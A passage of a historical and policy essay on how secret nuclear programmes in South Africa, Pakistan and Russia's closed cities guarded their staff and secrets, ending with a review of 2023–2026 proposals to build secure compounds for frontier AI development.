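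The program became much better hidden after Armscor, the state arms company, took over weapons production. In 1981 Armscor opened a factory called Circle about 20 kilometers west of Pretoria, deep inside a vehicle test track and at the end of a side road marked only "Workshop". An earth bank blocked the view from the nearest road. The managers refused to put sophisticated communications equipment on the roof because it might have interested foreign intelligence agencies. Trucks moved uranium at night, at first with military guards along the road. When nearby residents asked what was going on, Armscor removed the guards, and later shipments attracted less attention.

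About 100 people worked on the program in the early 1980s, but only about 20 of them built the devices. By 1989 there were 300, about half of them working directly on weapons. Horton puts the total over the program's life at 1,000, with six to twelve people making the important decisions. None of these figures appears to include everyone who worked at the uranium plant.

Circle employees needed a top secret clearance, and only native-born South Africans with no other citizenship could get one. They went home every evening to ordinary houses in and around Pretoria, so the state isolated them only during working hours. Employees found the windowless building claustrophobic and were relieved when better-lit buildings opened nearby.

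The citizenship rule probably worked more by selecting people with a stake in the government than by excluding foreigners. It must have drawn mostly on the white minority, many of whom believed communists were about to overrun the country. But the rule covered only the factory, and people elsewhere could leak information. In 1980, Renfrew Christie, an academic in Cape Town, went to prison for passing details of the nuclear program to the African National Congress (ANC), the main anti-apartheid movement, according to Green Left's *ANC demands full truth on nuclear weapons*. Dieter Gerhardt, a senior naval officer, spied for the Soviet Union.

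Neither man worked at Circle, and no spy is known to have worked there. Richelson (2006), in *U.S. Intelligence and the South African Bomb*, shows from declassified files that American intelligence did not know in the 1980s how far the bomb had progressed. Its guesses sometimes overstated the progress. The Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa A-Arms Program Since '70s Told* (1990) reported on CIA documents that called it almost certain that South Africa had exploded a bomb off its coast in September 1979. Stumpf points out that the country did not load enriched uranium into a device until that November.

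Secrecy slowed production because Circle had to make many parts it could otherwise have bought. It may also have hidden poor management. Robert Kelley, an American weapons engineer who examined the program in person, found that its engineers, physicists, military officers and politicians often worked at cross purposes, and that delays and internal rivalry helped to end it. The atomic energy scientists, who had designed the first device, became discouraged and began to leave after Armscor took over. Armscor kept up research on more advanced weapons partly to stop its own specialists from getting bored. Even so, the whole program cost less than 680 million rand, about $200 million when Stumpf was writing, and produced six finished weapons.

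### Why South Africa confessed

F. W. de Klerk, who became president in September 1989, ordered the weapons dismantled because the Cold War was ending, Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the bomb was preventing better relations with the West. The dismantling was as secret as the production. Workers tore out walls and concrete floors at Circle to remove every trace of uranium, so that the government could plausibly deny everything, and staff shredded most of the documents. South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and said nothing about its bombs, which the treaty did not require it to mention.

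The discovery of weapon-grade uranium led to the program's exposure. International inspectors arriving that November found a stockpile of the metal and suspected where it had come from. The press soon heard about it, and by late 1992 the ANC was accusing the government of hiding some of it. On March 24, 1993, de Klerk told parliament about the six bombs. In *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session*, he complained that the allegations were taking on "the dimensions of a campaign" and were harming the country's nuclear industry. The CIA's *South Africa* (1993), written the next day, also explains the announcement as an attempt to end the scrutiny.

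The South African government chose to disclose its nuclear weapons programme, but it did so under pressure and after destroying most of the evidence. The engineers did not come forward. Years later they still believed their secrecy undertakings bound them, according to Harris in *South Africa, Nuclear Weapons and Secrecy*.

### Khan and Kahuta

Pakistan's program was the largest of the three. In the 2000s Pakistani officials said that about 70,000 people worked in the nuclear complex and that some 2,000 of them had critical knowledge. Feroz Hassan Khan's *Eating Grass* (2012) is the fullest account from the Pakistani side. Khan, a retired brigadier, served in the military office that oversees the arsenal, so he knew many of the participants but also had reason to defend the institution. The title comes from Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who said in the 1960s that Pakistanis would eat grass if necessary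 to get a bomb. Feroz Khan attributes much of the scientists' commitment to Pakistan's defeat by India in 1971 and India's nuclear test in 1974.

Pakistan's most important recruit was Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist with a doctorate from a Belgian university. In 1972 he joined an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German consortium that enriched uranium with centrifuges. Urenco's centrifuges drew heavily on Gernot Zippe's work at Sukhumi. Khan's employer let him visit the enrichment plant and gave him German technical documents to translate. In September 1974 he wrote to Bhutto, by then prime minister, and offered his help. A colleague, Frits Veerman, saw centrifuge drawings in Khan's home and reported him. The Dutch authorities had him moved to less sensitive work but didn't stop him from traveling, and at the end of 1975 he left for Pakistan and stayed.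 He knew how the centrifuges worked and which companies made the parts.

In 1976 Bhutto gave Khan his own organization, separate from the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, which had been running the enrichment project. Khan's organization built its plant at Kahuta, a small town about an hour's drive from Islamabad. The army guarded the site with anti-aircraft weapons and kept foreigners out of the area. In June 1979 a group of men beat up the French ambassador and one of his diplomats when they drove near the site. But Kahuta was not a closed city like the Soviet ones, because many of the staff lived in Islamabad or Rawalpindi, and Khan had a villa in Islamabad.

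A. Q. Khan recruited Pakistani engineers working abroad, which was a sensible way to find skilled people but put secrecy at risk. He wrote letters about progress at Kahuta to an engineer in Canada, Abdul Aziz Khan, and Canadian police found them when they arrested the engineer in 1980. By then, orders placed with European companies had exposed the plant. Members of the British Parliament had asked about a British firm's sale of electrical equipment for the centrifuges, and German television had broadcast a program about A. Q. Khan. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in April 1979. It resumed aid after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, because it needed Pakistan's help, and did not cut it off again over the bomb until 1990. A. Q. Khan told an Indian journalist in 1987 that Pakistan had the bomb.

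The commission and Khan's laboratory became bitter rivals. Each designed a bomb and later developed missiles. The commission ran Pakistan's first nuclear tests in May 1998 with enriched uranium from Khan's laboratory, and scientists from the two organizations argued in public over who deserved the credit. As with Sarov and Snezhinsk, the state got two teams with an interest in finding each other's mistakes. But a single ministry supervised the Soviet institutes, while Khan answered only to the top of the government and controlled his own purchasing with little or no audit. The network he had built to buy around export controls also worked for selling.

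From 1987, Khan's associates sold centrifuge designs and parts to Iran. The network also supplied centrifuge technology to Libya and North Korea, and documents for a nuclear weapon to Libya. It collapsed in October 2003, when Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Khan confessed on television in February 2004. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day and placed him under house arrest.

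*Eating Grass* treats the sales mainly as the work of one unsupervised man. Khan later took back his confession and said the army had known about at least one shipment of centrifuges to North Korea. It is hard to believe that no officer noticed heavy equipment leaving a site guarded by soldiers, though some may have assumed he had permission. The guards at Kahuta watched for intruders, while Khan, who knew more than anyone else there, traveled abroad whenever he liked.

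### Small teams and closed cities compared

These programs show that a state can build a bomb without a closed city. None of them had to supply whole towns with cinemas, full shops and subsidized houses. Closed cities would not have prevented most of the exposures. Washington learned of Israel's program through business gossip, South Africa's through a satellite and Pakistan's through its purchases in Europe. American analysts had also identified nine of the ten Soviet nuclear cities from the air.

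The small programs were better at hiding what happened indoors. The United States could not tell how many bombs South Africa had, and outsiders underestimated Israel's arsenal until Vanunu's disclosures. A closed city might have stopped Vanunu by limiting his contacts and travel, although the guarded town of Los Alamos had at least four spies. It would not have stopped A. Q. Khan, whose position allowed him to ignore the rules.

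Loyalty mattered more than physical security, but a government can't easily create it. Israelis in the 1960s, white South Africans in the 1980s and Pakistanis after 1971 all had reasons to think their state might not survive. Hiring rules could reinforce this feeling but were a crude way to detect it. A. Q. Khan was born in Bhopal, in what is now India, so a birthplace rule like South Africa's would have excluded him. Pakistan would then have lost its most valuable recruit, though he might also never have sold nuclear technology to other countries.

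Exposure did the most harm where a foreign power was able and willing to stop the work. Taiwan also had a small secret program, which depended on a research reactor. Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of its nuclear research institute, was a CIA informant, and he left for the United States in January 1988. American officials then made Taiwan, which relied on American protection, shut down the reactor. Vanunu had revealed far more about Israel's weapons in 1986, but the reactor at Dimona kept running.

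## The collapse of the Soviet closed cities and the effort to keep weapons scientists at home, 1991 to today

When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, Russia inherited ten closed nuclear cities with about 750,000 residents, all dependent on a state that was running out of money. By comparison, when South Africa gave up its bombs, it had to find other work for a few hundred weapons staff, who already lived in and around Pretoria.

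### When the money stopped

On February 14, 1992, US Secretary of State James Baker visited the closed city of Chelyabinsk-70, now Snezhinsk. Hundreds of workers pressed their faces to the windows to see him. The journalist David Hoffman, who was there, describes the visit in Arms Control Wonk's *Brain Drain* (2010). Yevgeny Avrorin, the institute's scientific director, gave Baker a long list of products his staff could make, including artificial diamonds, fiber optics and equipment for nuclear medicine, but they had no investors and no way to reach any.

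State funding for science fell by 75 percent between 1991 and 1994, according to Ball and Gerber's 2004 lecture *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* Wages in the nuclear cities shrank, and the state often paid them several months late. Workers repeatedly went on strike over back pay, and some people tried to steal and smuggle nuclear material, according to Sokova, in *Russia's Ten Nuclear Cities*. The full shops and other privileges that had once made up for living behind a fence almost entirely disappeared.

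In the 1950s, the directors of Soviet weapons institutes were among the most privileged people in the country. By October 1996, the institute at Snezhinsk owed its staff several months' wages. That month its director, the physicist Vladimir Nechai, killed himself, and colleagues attributed his death to despair at being unable to pay them.

In 1998 the government changed the law to let the cities keep their own taxes and spend the revenue locally, hoping they would develop civilian industry. Instead, outside companies registered in the cities to avoid taxes elsewhere, and critics accused local officials of taking kickbacks for letting them in. The government ended the tax benefits in 2001.

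### What Western governments feared

In 1992, Western officials worried about a "brain drain" in which former Soviet weapons scientists who could no longer feed their families would sell their skills to Iran, Iraq, North Korea or a terrorist group. Nobody knew how many people could do serious harm this way. Glenn Schweitzer, an American who ran the largest aid program in its early days, estimated the core at about 60,000, including 20,000 nuclear specialists, with most of the rest working on missiles. Officials at the aid centers later gave a range of 30,000 to 75,000.

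One early case seemed to confirm the fear. In 1992 a large group of missile experts from Miass boarded a plane to North Korea at Moscow's main international airport, but the authorities took them off at the last minute. Some information suggests that representatives of the group had already visited North Korea to look at living and working conditions. Alexander Pikayev and Jon Wolfsthal describe the case in their introduction to Tikhonov's (2001) survey, *Russia's Nuclear and Missile Complex*, and called it the only known attempt of its kind by a large group.

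Experts could also pass on what they knew without emigrating. Parrish and Robinson (2000) point out that foreign students could learn about weapons technology at institutes in the former Soviet Union. In July 1998 the Russian government closed a program for Iranian students at a technical university in St. Petersburg on national security grounds. Later that year, according to Schweitzer's *Swords into Market Shares* (2000), two American journalists found Iranian business cards at several former biological weapons institutes around Moscow. The directors acknowledged the Iranian visits but denied any interest in helping to develop weapons.

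### The science center in Moscow

Three days after Baker visited Snezhinsk, he and President Boris Yeltsin announced the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC). The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia founded it to pay weapons scientists for civilian research. It began making grants in 1994, and a smaller center in Ukraine followed a year later.

Scientists proposed a project through their institute, and their government had to approve it. The center then sent the proposal to the donor countries, each of which chose what to fund. In Washington, officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments checked that the work was peaceful and that at least half the team had been senior weapons scientists. They turned down a proposal for a rocket that could launch several satellites at once because the same technology could launch several warheads. The center paid the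 scientists tax-free, directly into their personal bank accounts.

GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, reported that senior scientists received $20 to $22 a day, when the average Russian wage was about $4 a day. Three-quarters of the senior scientists on American-funded projects in 2000 worked on them for four and a half months or less. Someone who worked four and a half months would have earned about $2,000, roughly twice the average annual wage. By March 2001, donors had spent $283 million on projects through the Moscow center, with about 45 percent coming from the United States and 35 percent from the European Union.

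*The ISTC After Two Years* (1996), by a National Research Council committee that visited 13 institutes, judged that the International Science and Technology Center had met its main goal of offering scientists civilian work. At Sarov, about 50 projects were paying some 1,200 scientists for roughly half their time. The committee was less impressed by the center's efforts to help scientists find customers, because few of the scientists knew how companies worked. Their usual attitude was close to "We have a product, so you should buy it". One scientist praised the center for not being corrupt, which she thought unusual in Russia. The committee mostly met grant recipients, so their gratitude is poor evidence about scientists who had not received grants.

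The center's critics worried about what scientists did when they weren't working on its projects. A 1995 GAO report had noted that most grant recipients still worked for weapons institutes and might also be doing weapons research. Officials at the center replied that they had meant to make scientists less likely to sell their knowledge abroad, not to stop all weapons work in Russia. The committee found no evidence that the center's money had paid for military work, but a Russian institute that got part of its payroll from abroad could spend more of its own budget on warheads. In 2001 GAO added that the State Department could not check what scientists did outside its projects and relied on their governments to certify their weapons experience.

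Some Russians suspected the opposite, that foreigners were using the center to take their best ideas and scientists. By the 2000s, with oil revenue rising, officials also found the aid embarrassing. President Dmitry Medvedev ordered Russia's withdrawal in August 2010. "The mission has been accomplished," Sergei Kislyak, the ambassador to Washington, told a reporter, according to The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Quits 1Bln Aid for Weapons Program*. The Moscow office closed in July 2015, and the center moved to Astana, Kazakhstan, according to ISTC's *Withdrawal of the Russian Federation from the Agreement*.

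By 2012 the center had spent more than $860 million on about 2,760 projects with about 74,000 participants, according to the National Academies' *International Science and Technology Center*. That comes to about $11,600 per person, including equipment and overhead. More than 60,000 of the participants were Russian, which seems to be higher than most estimates of the number of senior weapons scientists in the whole Soviet Union, but the total includes junior staff and technicians. Many participants received very little.

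### Companies, laboratories and a very slow gate

The US Department of Energy ran two programs meant to create permanent jobs. The larger, Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention (IPP), started in 1994. It paired Russian institutes with an American national laboratory and, in most projects, an American company that matched the government's money, hoping to sell the result. The department had committed about $110 million to IPP by the end of 2000. By 2007 it credited the program with supporting more than 16,770 scientists, engineers and technicians and creating 2,790 long-term jobs in private companies.

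GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) found both totals unreliable. The auditors could reconstruct the payments for 97 projects with 6,453 participants. Of these participants, 54 percent claimed no experience with weapons of mass destruction, and they received 40 percent of the money. The program's rules required at least 60 percent of a project's staff to have Soviet-era weapons experience, and 58 of the 97 projects fell short. Fifteen percent of the participants were born in 1970 or later and were too young to have worked on Soviet weapons. Officials at ten Russian and Ukrainian weapons institutes told GAO that the U.S. program helped them hire and keep young scientists.

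The job count had similar problems. The department relied on the companies and institutes to report how many jobs they had created, and did not check their figures. One Russian institute, credited with 350 jobs, told the auditors that only 160 people had worked on the projects, mostly part-time.

The department accepted eight of GAO's eleven recommendations but refused to reassess whether it still needed the program, arguing that it had already done so. GAO replied that the earlier reviews, from 2004 and 2006, had covered several programs together and were out of date. A senior Russian nuclear official had told the auditors that the program was no longer relevant. According to Arnaudo's *GAO Report Chides Energy Department Program*, some members of Congress also objected that a few of the institutes receiving money were helping to build Iran's nuclear power plant at Bushehr.

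The second program, the Nuclear Cities Initiative, worked only inside the closed cities. The American and Russian governments agreed on it in September 1998, and it started with Sarov, Snezhinsk and Zheleznogorsk. Russian officials said the cities needed 30,000 to 50,000 new jobs. American officials at one point expected to spend up to $600 million over five years, but Congress allowed only $7.5 million in 2000 and $26.6 million in 2001.

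GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001) reported that the Department of Energy's Nuclear Cities Initiative had spent $15.9 million by the end of 2000, of which 70 percent stayed in the United States, mostly at the national laboratories. The initiative employed about 370 people, largely part-time. Many were programmers at a computing center in Sarov who still drew salaries from the weapons institute. About half of the projects were not meant to create jobs for scientists. They included school exchanges, medical equipment and small loans, which went mostly to shops selling clothes and household goods. Department officials argued that better services would attract investors, but none of the business people GAO interviewed said such services would make them more likely to invest. The department agreed with GAO's recommendations, which included spending more of the money in Russia. Congress had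 already ordered it to spend at least 51 percent there in 2001.

By then, only one of eight commercial projects had created jobs, at a Snezhinsk company that six former institute employees had founded to sell bar-code equipment. In Zheleznogorsk, an American official proposed growing canola for oil, but the mayor preferred barley, which could be made into beer and vodka and bring in taxes. When the official tried to promote her plan, she could not get permission to enter the city.

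The access restrictions that had protected Soviet secrets now kept out customers and investors who might have given the scientists other work. Visitors had to apply at least 45 days ahead, and the Russian government sometimes refused them. The department listed 25 refusals since 1999, including refusals of members of Congress and its own staff. Several companies told GAO that the 45-day wait would cause serious problems for their ventures, and bankers had to bring people out of the cities to train them. The Russian nuclear ministry called the problem greatly exaggerated, and some officials suspected that the initiative was a cover for collecting weapons data. The agreement expired in September 2006, and the two governments did not renew it.

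The most successful venture GAO found received no American government help. A large American computer company started hiring former weapons scientists in Sarov in about 1994 and employed about 100 of them by 2001. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a private American foundation, tried to avoid the restrictions on entering the city by working outside it. According to NTI's *New Opportunities for Russia's Closed Cities*, it spent more than $2 million, including $1 million on a loan fund for civilian businesses and $1 million on a technology park, announced in 2005, just outside Sarov's fence. NTI also supported a company there that sold engineering and computing services. Its account does not include how many jobs resulted.

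The commercial programs created very few of the 30,000 jobs that Russian officials wanted. The grants were more useful because they did not depend on finding a market. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, thought they had been "a lifeline" in the 1990s for people who might otherwise have become desperate enough to sell their services. Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon official, thought the help to weapons institutes had probably undone whatever good the center did. Both may be right, because a grant that kept a physicist from working for Iran could also keep that physicist working on Russian warheads.

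### What scientists told the pollsters

Valentin Tikhonov, a Russian sociologist of migration, conducted one of two surveys that tried to measure how tempted the scientists were to work abroad. For the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, he surveyed staff in five nuclear cities and at three missile enterprises in open towns. In the nuclear cities, 62 percent earned less than $50 a month, 58 percent had taken second jobs and 89 percent said their living conditions had declined since 1992. Yet only 14 percent said they would like to work outside Russia. More worryingly, 6 percent said they would move "any place at all". One respondent saw no cause for concern: "after all, I will be working, not robbing or killing."

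Missile workers seemed to be under less financial pressure than nuclear staff but were keener to emigrate. Tikhonov found that 28 percent of missile workers had second jobs and 67 percent thought economic conditions had got worse. Twenty-five percent wanted to emigrate, and 21 percent said they would work in another country's military industry. If poverty were the main reason for leaving, the nuclear staff should have been more eager to go. The closed cities may have made them less eager by selecting loyal people or by making emigration seem unrealistic. Or missile engineers may have had skills that were easier to sell.

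In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), Deborah Yarsike Ball of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory in California and Theodore Gerber, a sociologist at the University of Wisconsin, studied whether the grants made a difference. They surveyed more than 600 physicists, chemists and biologists at twenty institutes. Half had received Western grants, 12 percent had applied unsuccessfully, and the rest had never applied. The Russian nuclear ministry would not let the researchers into its institutes, so the survey left out the people at Sarov and Snezhinsk who knew most about nuclear weapons.

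Twenty-one percent of the scientists said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. The share was 12 percent among those who had received a Western grant and 25 percent among those who had not. Older scientists, women and people living around Moscow were less willing to go. Experience in weapons research made no difference.

Ball concluded that "the programs work". The difference between 12 and 25 percent is large, and no earlier study had compared grant winners with other scientists. But the grants were not awarded at random. The scientists who won them probably had better contacts and better prospects in Europe or America, which would have made Iran less attractive even without a grant. The American program that paid for many of the grants also paid for the survey. Scientists who said they would consider a job in Syria were also still far from taking one.

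The economist Ina Ganguli made a better comparison in *Saving Soviet Science* (2017), which studied grants that the financier George Soros paid for soon after the Soviet collapse. More than 28,000 scientists received them, and most of the grants were worth $500, which was large compared with a researcher's salary at the time. Applicants had to have published enough in leading journals, so Ganguli could compare scientists just above and just below the cutoff, who were otherwise much alike. The grants more than doubled the publications of scientists near the cutoff and made them significantly more likely to stay in science.

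This is fairly strong evidence that modest sums can keep scientists working in a crisis. It probably reveals little about bomb designers, who would seldom have qualified for the money because they had spent their careers writing reports they could not publish. Ganguli also measured whether people stayed in science, and could not know who would otherwise have gone to work for a hostile government.

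### Why so few seem to have gone

The aid can't be the only reason so few scientists are known to have left for hostile states. The Moscow center made its first grants in 1994, and there were hardly any known cases in the two years before, even though pay had already collapsed.

Many of the scientists felt it would be wrong to go. Ball and Gerber found that their respondents felt strongly responsible for how others would use their research, and that most put Russia's national interest above their own. A majority approved of limits on weapons researchers' right to work abroad. These answers may partly reflect what people thought they ought to say, but they fit what the scientists did. The security police had also spent decades choosing who could live in the closed cities, and would have kept out most people whose loyalty they doubted.

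Exit control had weakened but not disappeared. Russian law still lets the state refuse a passport to anyone who has handled important secrets, normally for up to five years after their last access. The authorities enforced this kind of rule by taking the Miass group off the plane. The fence also made the nuclear cities harder for foreign recruiters to enter. Iranian officials could leave their business cards at biological institutes near Moscow, but a visit to Sarov needed the Russian government's approval.

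Moving to Iran or North Korea also had little appeal. A 55-year-old nuclear designer might own his apartment and have children and parents in the same town, and he probably spoke neither Persian nor Korean. Under a European proposal, aid to the nuclear cities would focus on older scientists, on the theory that they would have the most trouble finding new jobs in Russia and so posed the greater risk. Ball and Gerber's results suggest that older scientists were less likely to leave.

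People who wanted to leave weapons work had better choices, and thousands of scientists moved into other careers in Russia or emigrated. In Dawn's *Leftover nuclear nightmares* (2001), Pikayev said that many had left the closed cities but had gone to the West. Few hostile governments could have employed a warhead designer anyway, because a state without plutonium or enriched uranium has little use for one.

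Still, at least one man with relevant knowledge did go to Iran. The International Atomic Energy Agency reported in November 2011 that a foreign expert had worked there from about 1996 to 2002, officially to help make tiny diamonds with explosives, and had lectured on the physics of explosions. One of the agency's member states said he had spent much of his career in his own country's nuclear weapons program. The press identified him as Vyacheslav Danilenko, who had worked at Snezhinsk for decades. He denied that he was a nuclear scientist or had helped with a bomb. Danilenko traveled openly for a plausible civilian project, so the usual picture of a starving physicist slipping across a border describes the risk poorly. Explosively made diamonds were also the sort of product that Snezhinsk's managers had been trying to sell in 1992.

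Hoffman points out that the Moscow center knew how many scientists it had helped but not how many it had missed. Nobody knows how many people advised foreign governments on short visits or by telephone and email, though Western intelligence agencies found evidence that Russian engineers had helped Iran's missile program. No nuclear defectors are known, which is reassuring mainly because a bomb program employing many Russians would have been hard to hide for thirty years. There could still have been a few more cases like Danilenko's.

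### The cities today

All ten nuclear cities remain closed in 2026, along with a few dozen other towns, most of them military. Outsiders need permission to enter, and only residents or people with official approval can buy a home there. But the cities now appear on maps under their own names, and residents without access to secrets can travel as freely as other Russians. The state now places its strictest limits on people with security clearances, wherever they live.

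Those limits have tightened in wartime. In April 2023 parliament raised the maximum sentence for treason to life, and since that December people whom the state has barred from foreign travel have had to hand in their passports. The best-known treason cases have involved scientists in open cities who worked with foreigners. In 2018 security officers arrested Viktor Kudryavtsev, a researcher in his seventies in the Moscow suburb of Korolev, and accused him of passing secrets to a Belgian institute. The institute was his partner in a European research project that Russian officials had approved. He died in 2021, before his trial. In 2024 courts in St. Petersburg and Moscow convicted two specialists in high-speed flight from one Novosibirsk institute, Anatoly Maslov and Alexander Shiplyuk, and sentenced them to 14 and 15 years. Colleagues had protested in an open letter that reviewers had repeatedly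 checked the accused scientists' papers for secrets. Another Novosibirsk physicist, Dmitry Kolker, had advanced cancer when officers took him from a clinic in 2022, and he died two days later.

Judges hear these cases in secret, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the accused gave away something important. But scientists can see that any foreign contact is risky, including the kind that Western governments paid for and Russian ministries approved in the 1990s. That probably deters leaks, but it must also discourage young people from taking up the work and isolate those who do from foreign colleagues who could correct them.

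Residents of Russia's closed cities favored the fence in the 1990s and still have financial reasons to want it. Under a 1992 law, the federal budget helps pay a closed city's extra costs, and a city that opened would risk losing this money. Residents of Oak Ridge had a similar worry when the US government proposed opening its gates. It is hard to judge how many residents of Russia's closed cities would now prefer open ones, since they have reason to be careful about what they tell strangers.

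Pikayev and Wolfsthal warned in 2001 that Russia might have as much trouble attracting new weapons experts as keeping the old ones at home. By late 2024 the state nuclear corporation, Rosatom, which runs both weapons plants and civilian power stations, needed twice as many young employees as Russian universities were producing. It had to hire 57,000 graduates by 2030, according to www1.ru's *Russia's Nuclear Shield Overwhelmed by Staffing Shortages* (2024). Universities blamed a shortage of good physics and mathematics teachers in schools. They proposed building campuses inside the closed cities so that graduates would be less tempted to take jobs elsewhere.

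## Proposals to move frontier AI development into secure compounds, 2023–2026

Between 2023 and 2026, several people in the AI field proposed enclaves for their colleagues. By December 2026, no government had announced one. The proposals range from a treaty organization whose staff could work remotely to a compound that researchers could not freely leave. They differ mainly because their writers want to protect different things.

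### A bunker and a consortium

The earliest of these ideas was a shelter. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told his team, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can reason as well as a person. People who were there described the remark to the journalist Karen Hao, and *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025) recounts it from her book.

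Sutskever expected governments to want the technology so badly that its makers would need protection, and he said that going into the bunker would be optional. His bunker was meant to protect the scientists, whereas the fences of the closed cities protected the state's secrets, partly from the scientists themselves. He may not have had a practical plan in mind. One researcher who heard him told Hao that Sutskever belonged to a group who believed AGI would bring "a rapture". Neither Sutskever nor OpenAI answered Fortune's request for comment.

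In 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis published the first detailed proposal, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. It called for one highly secure international facility, the only place in the world where anyone could develop advanced AI. Member states would ban everyone else from training a model with more than $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations. That was about a twentieth of what OpenAI is thought to have used to train GPT-4, its best model that year.

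Under one proposal, scientists would pass strict background checks and accept "lifestyle monitoring". They would work in separate compartments on computers not connected to the internet. Anyone who broke a secrecy agreement could go to prison, and a further contract would stop people from working on similar projects after they left. The site would be in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore.

Hausenloy and colleagues concede that nobody would need to move, because researchers can work remotely. They write that only the computers would have to be in one place, or that the consortium could be a network of fewer than ten laboratories, though they acknowledge that a network would be harder to secure and control. Patrols and biometric gates would do little to protect a method that a scientist discusses from an apartment in another country.

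Some proponents also argue that secrets can stay secret with enough effort, because the American military hid the nature of the Manhattan Project from 1942 to 1946 despite employing 130,000 people. But the government announced the project in August 1945, and the Soviet Union had at least four sources at Los Alamos before then. The military hid the project from the public but not from a rival government, and rival governments are the main threat to an AI project.

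### "See you in the desert"

The proposal closest to Los Alamos came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. According to Harris and Harris, OpenAI fired him, allegedly for leaking sensitive information, after he wrote an internal memo criticizing its security. In *IV. The Project*, part of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the American government would be in charge of building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location. The merged laboratory might be a contractor, like Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and he did not expect the army to employ the researchers.

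In the security chapter of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner proposes that all researchers work in a SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility), a sealed and guarded room or building for handling classified US information. They would need clearances, take regular integrity tests and work under constant monitoring, and several people would have to approve running any piece of code. Staff would also have "substantially reduced freedoms to leave". He does not say whether this means leaving the site, the country or the job.

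He thinks the government should not repeat the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which Congress and even the vice president did not know about. He suggests that the Senate confirm the new project's senior officials.

Aschenbrenner says his main claim is a forecast, but in the same essay he calls a government project the only sane option and argues for starting it early, so it is fair to read him as recommending it too. It is too early to judge the forecast. He expected the move between late 2026 and 2028, and in December 2026 the companies were still separate and their researchers still worked in ordinary offices.

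He wants to enclose the researchers because he worries that algorithmic secrets will leak. By his account, thousands of people at the leading companies had access to the most important secrets in 2024, and some talked about them at parties. He estimates that only dozens of people at any company need the details of a particular breakthrough, so a government could vet, separate and closely watch that group.

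His own examples raise doubt about whether this requires a compound. He has heard that someone at a quantitative trading firm such as Jane Street could give away the firm's advantage in an hour's conversation, yet these firms keep their secrets while working in ordinary offices. He replies that trading firms don't face the full effort of Chinese intelligence. An unnamed security expert told him that even after a crash program, a private company would probably lose its model weights if stealing them were China's top priority. That may be right, but it is one person's estimate.

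### A Manhattan Project without the fence

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended funding a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI. This gave the comparison official standing, but the commission had in mind the wartime project's funding and priority. It asked for long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and for preferential access to scarce supplies. It proposed no rules on where researchers would live or whether they could leave.

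A president might be able to centralize frontier AI development without a new law. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) examines the Defense Production Act, which lets the president control the distribution of materials, services and facilities for national defense. A president could claim most of the necessary computing power for one project, which would in effect ban frontier training elsewhere without nationalizing any company. Experts disagree about whether this could work in practice, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

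Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, prefers a different precedent, the European physics laboratory CERN, which many countries fund and manage together. His *My recent lecture at Berkeley* describes a civilian project in which a growing group of countries and companies would first build highly secure chips and data centers, then work out how to make advanced AI safe, and only after that pool their resources to make it more capable. The project could be spread over several sites.

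Brundage distinguishes a project's security from its secrecy. He would keep the model weights secret, but he thinks a project that hid its existence or its plans would lose the outside criticism it needed to find its mistakes, and would alarm rivals into racing. The Israeli weapons group at Rafael also had too few outside critics. Brundage would still try dividing algorithmic secrets between teams, so that one leaker could not reveal everything. He admits that this may go too far, because outsiders also need to be able to trust what the project tells them. He acknowledges that the idea is unfinished and is unsure whether to keep its name.

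### A remote site, and a fictional one

In April 2025 Harris and Harris, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, published the most practical plan for an American enclave. They had spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including former special forces soldiers, intelligence officers and AI researchers. They want new buildings far from cities for both the research and the computers, because in a crowded city a spy can point a laser microphone at an office from a neighboring building without attracting attention. Researchers told them that a single insight could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. Distance would also protect the neighbors if an enemy attacked the site. A former special forces operator who toured a $2 billion data center estimated that an attack costing under $20,000 could destroy a key component, and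 the center's security manager thought repairs would take at least six months.

Under Harris and Harris's proposals, investigators would check employees' relatives and travel histories in detail, and the project would monitor employees' communications and inspect their personal phones and laptops. Harris and Harris were told that the ordinary process for a top secret clearance is too slow for this and overlooks useful data. They propose that private firms do the checks and that an executive order let companies hire and fire based on the results. They would also expand a program that lets the American national laboratories give foreign scientists limited access to secrets. Their personnel proposals include no limit on resigning.

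Harris and Harris do not think the site could be hidden. Everyone they asked, from intelligence officers to energy specialists, agreed that its power consumption would reveal it. The intelligence specialists thought that splitting the computers between several states would not help, because spies could attack the cables connecting them. The history of the closed cities supports the view that the site would be found, since American analysts found most of the Soviet ones from the air. A modern training site would also need far more electricity than a town of weapon designers.

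Harris and Harris's evidence is hard to check because they name few of their sources and many details are blacked out in the published version. Sources who have spent their careers breaking into buildings are also likely to see many ways in. They are good witnesses on how an attack might work, but less good at judging how much research is worth losing for better security. Harris and Harris acknowledge that losing research is a real danger.

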